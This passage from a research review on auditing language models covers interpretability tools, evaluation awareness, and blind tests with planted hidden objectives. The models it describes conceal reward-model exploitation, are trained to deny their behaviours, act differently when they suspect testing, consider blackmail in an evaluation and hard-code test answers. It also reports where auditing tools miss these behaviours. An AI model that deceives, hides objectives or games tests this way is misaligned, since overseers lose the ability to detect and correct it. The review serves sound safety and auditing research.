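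In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer. An attribution graph, which estimates how SAE latents affect an output, supported this account. In the graph, a latent for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

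The researchers also tested descriptions by editing them. For the couplet in which Claude plans to rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. The model switched its rhyme about half the time. Adding a vector built from the word "mouse" might just make "mouse" more likely, so they avoided this problem in a second experiment, where the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made Opus 4.6 give odd numbers more often than a random vector did, although the original behaviour was fragile and did not reproduce on Anthropic's public interface.

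In each of these cases, a description pointed to something real. Estimating precision would also require the number of suggestions that researchers followed up but could not confirm. The same four published cases would mean a precision of 20% if the researchers followed up 20 suggestions, or 100% if they followed up only those four. Estimating recall would require a list of problems known from another source, to count how many the descriptions missed.

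### Unspoken awareness of being evaluated

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves differently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for recognition that Opus 4.6 didn't express. They took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the transcript if the description for any of them referred to a test. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), this method flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never said it suspected a test. It also flagged 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but under 1% of ordinary conversations.

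Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered activations towards a direction for being tested and fell when they steered away. When they rewrote prompts from eleven evaluations to sound more realistic, it fell or stayed the same in every one, though several differences were within noise. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond the same way. The steering result is harder to attribute to formatting, because the direction came from telling the model that it was being tested. But that direction might represent the topic of testing rather than a belief that a test is under way.

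In an evaluation where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, the model wrote down its suspicion more often than the NLA measure detected it, which is direct evidence that the measure misses cases. Sampling only 50 tokens from a response of several thousand explains part of the gap, but even tokens right next to the written suspicion had descriptions that didn't mention it. The absence of a flag is therefore weak evidence that a model was unaware.

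### Finding a planted motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a test with a known answer, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score responses during training. The model had learned about these flaws from invented research documents, and it concealed its motive when it did things like add chocolate to recipes. An AI agent investigated the model and succeeded if it found the common cause of the odd behaviours.

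With an NLA but no access to the model's training data, the agent won 12–15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Without an NLA, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. If runs were independent, the chance of at least one win in ten attempts would be 72–80% with an NLA and at most 26% without one, though the investigator would still have to recognise the correct report. The NLA was trained only on generic text, but it started from a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained traces of the invented documents.

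The NLA helped the agent connect odd behaviours to their cause but did not significantly increase the number of behaviours it found. The choice of layer also mattered, since NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not the motive behind them. When the agent could search the documents from the model's initial training, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

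Planted motives may also be easier to read than natural ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary conversations and tested what caused them by editing the prompts. Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a function in 26 of 30 attempts when its parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". A predictor model then judged which edits would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with help from NLAs, activation oracles or SAEs than from the transcript alone. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but they explicitly connected the two for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

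### Access and cost

Building an NLA from copies of the target model requires the target's weights. Someone with a finished NLA and stored activation vectors from the right layer can get descriptions without the original inputs, but can't check the descriptions against those inputs. Testing an edited description also requires changing the target's activations while it runs.

The copy need not match the target exactly. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reused NLAs without retraining on lightly fine-tuned versions of their targets, and reconstruction got noticeably worse only for the largest model. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a reader based on the small model Qwen3-4B decoded activations from larger models better than readers matched to those models did. An outsider might therefore not need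 the target's weights, but would presumably still need many of its activations, paired with the texts that produced them, for training.

Computing power also limits this method. Reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B's NLA took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would require generating about 5 million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing generate fewer descriptions by averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. Averaging made invented facts easier to detect when they spanned several tokens, but it diluted the signal from a secret word that showed up mainly at one position.

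## Blind tests under different levels of access

The Claude Opus 4.6 audit could not show how many problems the descriptions missed, because nobody had a complete list of that model's problems. In a blind test, researchers train a rule or behaviour into a model and count how often investigators who haven't been told what it is can identify it with a given set of tools. This measures how much actual investigators gain from more access, while the uniqueness theorems show what can be lost in principle when units are hidden.

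A blind test measures only whether someone using the tool reaches a correct conclusion about the network, and the same investigation without the tool provides a baseline. Label scores don't measure this, because a label may predict a latent's activations well even though the latent has nothing to do with the behaviour in question, and latents in random networks can have good labels too. A blind test measures the tool and its user together, so a failure may be due to either.

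### Ten answers and a hidden rule

An internal tool can look useful even when the investigator could have found the answer just by asking the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*. They control for it by training some models to explain themselves truthfully, some falsely and some not at all.

Each model in Pando reads ten named facts and answers yes or no. Depending on the scenario, it decides whether to buy a car, whether to choose a film, or whether a request violates a policy. The hidden rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the facts. A two-fact rule might accept cars above $50,000 only if they are new, and cheaper cars only if they are used.

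The researchers trained copies of Gemma-2-2B on 100,000 examples each and kept the 720 that followed their rule at least 95% of the time, 20 for each combination of four rule sizes, three scenarios and three kinds of explanation. The truthful models learned to add a reason that names the facts in the real rule, while the deceptive models learned to give a reason based on a different rule that shares no facts with the real one.

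The investigator is a pair of language models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1. It receives ten random inputs with the tested model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool applied to the same inputs. GPT-5.1 writes the rule it infers, and GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 other inputs. The score is the share of the tested model's answers that GPT-4.1 predicts correctly.

### A limit on what internal signals can add

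Let D be the ten questions and answers, V the model's stated explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Acc\*(D, V) is the accuracy of the best possible predictor of Y that sees D, V and X, and Acc\*(D, V, W) is the accuracy of the best one that also sees W. Zhong and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The last term, I, is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y, on average, for someone who already has D, V and X. The gain can't be negative because the best predictor can always ignore W. The upper limit holds because the best predictor gives the more probable answer, so W can help only by changing the probability of "yes". The gain is at most the average size of that change, which Pinsker's inequality bounds in terms of I.

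A tool that adds no information beyond the outputs and the explanation therefore can't improve the best prediction. Even a tool that adds information may not improve it. If W moves the probability of "yes" from 0.8 to 0.9 on half of the inputs and to 0.7 on the rest, the best guess is still "yes" every time. The bound is also loose, since it requires only 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats (about 0.007 bits) for a gain of five percentage points. And it applies to perfect predictors, while a real investigator may be misled by a tool or fail to make full use of the ten answers.

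### Which internal methods helped

The table gives the percentage of answers predicted correctly, with a margin of error of about two points.

| Extra information | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
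| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model for an explanation worked better than any internal tool when the explanation was truthful. Otherwise, the best tools were gradients and RelP, which raised accuracy by about three to five points. Gradients estimate how much each fact in the input affects the margin between "yes" and "no", and RelP calculates similar scores with modified gradients. RelP's advantage was about ten points when three answers were available instead of ten.

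RelP was better at revealing which facts the rule used than at revealing the whole rule. Without explanations, the investigator's list of relevant facts had an F1 of 0.78 with RelP and 0.62 without it. On four-fact rules, accuracy was only 61% with RelP and 57% without it, because these rules have 15 decision points and ten examples can't determine all of them.

A baseline with no internal access and no language model sampled many decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten answers and took a majority vote. With false explanations, it reached 78.5% accuracy, almost the same as RelP. Much of RelP's gain in accuracy could therefore come from better use of the outputs, at least for someone who knows that the rule is a decision tree. A real auditor wouldn't know this. RelP still identified the relevant facts more reliably than the vote did.

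To find out why the other tools failed, the researchers measured what each tool's scores depended on in the car scenario. Whether a fact belonged to the rule explained 56% of the variation in scores for RelP and 19% for gradients, but at most about 2% for the logit lens and several SAE methods. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored, so "brand" scored about the same whether or not the model used it. Probes are hard to interpret for the same reason, since information can be present in a model without being used. The SAEs may also have been at a disadvantage, because they were published SAEs for Gemma 2 and may have had no latents for a rule planted later.

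An AI agent then spent about 25 hours trying to improve on these tools. After 78 experiments it had gained one or two points over RelP and found no new source of information.

### Fourteen hidden behaviours

The rules in Pando are tidy, and the investigator knows which ten facts to consider. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a more open-ended task. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, either with examples of good denials alone or with a stronger method that also penalised confessions. Combining the behaviours, planting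 methods and kinds of denial training gave them 56 models. According to their summary of the work, the stronger method cut confessions by the document-trained models from about 51% of test prompts to about 2%.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them was right. The success rate is therefore a kind of recall, and a successful run may include up to nine wrong guesses. Each configuration had 16 runs per model.

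Chat alone succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools all query the model from outside, in ways that a normal chat window doesn't allow:

| Tool | Success with prompts written by the agent | Success with many prompts written by a helper model |
|---|---|---|
| Have the model continue raw text, with no chat format | about 35% | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's message | about 35% | 53.2% |
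| Force the model's reply to begin with chosen words | about 35% | 51.6% |

The internal tools were SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. On document-trained models with the milder denial training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with the same denial training, and they lowered success by three to four points on models with the stronger denial training. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and given the stronger denial training, no internal or outside tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

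In one document-trained model that was hostile to AI regulation, chat alone revealed the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. Adding SAE latents, some of which concerned AI governance, raised this to 8. Activation oracles raised it to 14, and two of the outside tools raised it to 15. No internal tool helped reveal the behaviour that favoured Anthropic researchers, probably because the SAEs, oracles and logit lens read activations from a fixed set of 50 generic prompts. A concept that matters only when the user works at Anthropic may never have been active on those prompts. Having the model write the user's message revealed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic.

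### Why accurate tools didn't help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked each tool's output without the agent and found that a tool could reveal good evidence without improving the agent's results. They offer three explanations for this tool-to-agent gap.

In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used this useful tool. This partly explains why a helper that generated the prompts automatically made such a difference.

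Misleading output also drew agents away from approaches that would have worked. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, which agents then investigated. Their success rate with this tool was 22.3%, well below their rate with chat alone.

Recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than working out an unknown behaviour from the evidence, so a judge who already knows the answer will tend to overrate a tool. For example, one model hard-coded the expected answers to programming tests and presented them as complete solutions. The SAE found latents for the input and output formats of programming problems, but agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026, and the researchers expect that the gap between recognising a behaviour and working it out may narrow as agents improve.

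AuditBench and Pando both found that SAEs and the logit lens helped little. AuditBench didn't include gradient attribution, the only approach that worked consistently in Pando. Gradient attribution would be hard to transfer to AuditBench, because it explains a chosen output, such as "yes" instead of "no", and an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour doesn't know which output to explain.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

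Four teams of human investigators took the same kind of test in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They examined the altered Claude 3.5 Haiku that was later used to test natural language autoencoders. The model had learned about 52 invented flaws in reward models, and researchers had trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which is good evidence that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

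Three teams could examine a sample of the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth had no access to the data and failed. This is weak evidence that access mattered, because if one team was going to fail for an unrelated reason, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without data. The way the other teams succeeded is stronger evidence. They found the small set of documents about reward models in the data, and could then read the list of flaws or ask the model about them.

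The fastest success came from one researcher who used an SAE and took 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active latents until they found one for reward-model flaws. Anthropic later found that searching the training documents for text similar in meaning to that sentence worked just as well. The SAE had a clearer advantage when the team started from an odd behaviour, such as putting chocolate in an omelette. A search for similar text returned only recipes, whereas some of the latents active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward-model flaws. Switching those latents on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

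### Output probabilities alone

At one extreme of access, an outsider can send pictures to an image classifier and see only the probability it gives each class, without even the names of the classes. Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, look for words that describe a class under these conditions:

1. Start with the prompt "a picture of a random object" and have an image generator draw it.
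2. Send the picture to the classifier and record the probability of the class under study.
3. Tell a language model whether that probability is rising or falling and how far it is from the target. This model suggests a change, and another language model rewrites the prompt.
4. Repeat up to 1,000 times, or until the classifier chooses the class for ten pictures in a row.

The method also takes words from the successful prompts, has the generator draw each one separately, and keeps the five that produce the highest probabilities. The researchers tested it on 30 classes and scored how closely the five words matched the true class name, with 1 indicating the same meaning.

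| Method | Access | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | Weights and images | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| WWW | Weights and images | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| DEXTER | Weights | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| UNBOX | Output probabilities | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Random words | None | 0.03 | 0.03 |

CLIP-Dissect and WWW are designed to label neurons, so the researchers had to combine the labels of several neurons to describe a class. The result for the vision transformer therefore doesn't mean that outputs reveal more than weights do. In a comparison with real images of each class, UNBOX's words also scored well below the true class names, at 0.56 and 0.43 against 0.90.

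UNBOX can also find associations that a classifier shouldn't rely on. One test used bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Starting from "a picture of a bird", the method found "branch" for land birds and "water" for water birds.

The method recovers a list of concepts that make one output more likely. It can't show which components detect them, or whether the network represents other concepts that don't strongly affect any class. The image generator may also introduce its own associations. If it tends to draw huskies in snow, "husky" may score well for a class that actually depends on snow.

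### Weights alone

At the other extreme, an investigator has all the weights but doesn't run the network, and so sees no activations. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could read a small network's weights as text and name the game it had learned to play. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were each right in 12 of 12 attempts, and their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights.

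Most of the information came from the input layer, where each weight corresponds to a known square of the board and a known kind of object. Squares where an object never appeared keep their small initial weights for that object. A person can see much the same thing in a simple heat map of these weights. Given a network trained on Whac-A-Mole, Astra located all nine holes and named the game in all three attempts. But it thought the player collected moles by stepping on them and should avoid the action for hitting them.

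It is also hard to find out what an output means without inputs. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Opus 5.5 the weights of several image classifiers. One was trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known dataset with four classes of vehicle and six of animal. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to different output positions. Opus still grouped those four outputs together, but gave them the names of the animals that normally occupy those positions. It also mistook a satellite-image classifier with 99.6% accuracy for a classifier of animal photographs, and called the output for trees "frog". Most of these results come from single runs, but they suggest that the model got the grouping from the weights and the names from memory.

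*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) found similarly mixed results when Opus 5.5 could analyse weights with Python. Opus 5.5 identified the attention heads that copy earlier text in all 15 runs on small language models. But in every run it said that the training language was English, although the models had learned Python code, romanised Japanese and English.

In an auditing test, Goworek and colleagues gave Astra two small language models and told it that one had been poisoned so that a trigger word would make that model write gibberish. Astra had to read the weights without running any code.

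| Choice between two sets of weights | Correct |
|---|---|
| Clean model, or one poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 |
| Clean model, or one poisoned by later training | 7 of 10 |
| Harmless or malicious persona | 23 of 32 |
| Harmless persona or one with a hidden trigger | 13 and 17 of 32, at two reasoning settings |

Guessing would get at least 7 of 10 right about 17% of the time, so only the first and third rows are good evidence of skill. Even there, Astra never found a trigger or described the malicious behaviour. Changes in the vectors of rarely used tokens let it recognise the model that had been poisoned throughout training, but it wrongly took those tokens for the trigger. A real auditor also seldom has a clean version of the model for comparison.

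Results vary with the tools, the model doing the analysis, and the size of the network being analyzed. In the original study, Astra failed in all four attempts to tell from weights which of two models was sycophantic, but succeeded on all three pairs once it could see attention patterns. In Kundu's version, Opus 5.5 succeeded in six of six runs from weights alone. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites work by Liu and Yang in which Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse with 3,457.

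The weights alone can be enough to work out what a network computes if it is built like a program. Astra wrote a network for the game Breakout in which only 815 of 20,486 weights were nonzero. Opus 5.5 and Astra each translated it into Python without running the network, and both translations made the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. Ordinary training does not produce networks this simple, because nearly all the weights end up in use.

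### Planted behaviours and ordinary training

Planting a behaviour by fine-tuning tends to leave a compact trace in the weights. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares the weights before and after fine-tuning and finds that the change in behaviour is concentrated along the main direction of the difference. Pando and AuditBench both used a training method that encourages this, low-rank adapters, which restrict how the weights can change. In Pando, the change to each affected weight matrix could have at most eight independent directions. A concept that develops over a model's whole training is not restricted in this way, and there may be no earlier version of the model without the concept to compare against.

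Zhong and colleagues argue that methods that fail in such a favourable setting are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. This is plausible for tools that read the altered model directly, but less so for published SAEs, which were trained on activations that contained the model's original concepts but not the planted rule. Their failure to find planted rules therefore doesn't show that they miss original concepts at the same rate.

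The success rates also depend heavily on how researchers plant the behaviour. For the same 14 behaviours, AuditBench's tools averaged 51.3% on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest, and nobody knows which kind a naturally misbehaving model would resemble. Comparisons between tools on the same models generalise better, though the tools' ranking also changed from one kind of model to another.

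Planted behaviours are most useful for measuring misses, since the researchers know what was there to find. They are less useful for measuring false alarms, because Llama 3.3 also has quirks that nobody planted, and an agent that reported one would get no credit for it. To measure precision on concepts from ordinary training, researchers have to establish what causes a natural behaviour, as Karvonen, Ong and colleagues did by editing prompts. But such edits can confirm only causes that appear in the prompt, not an objective that the model has in every conversation.
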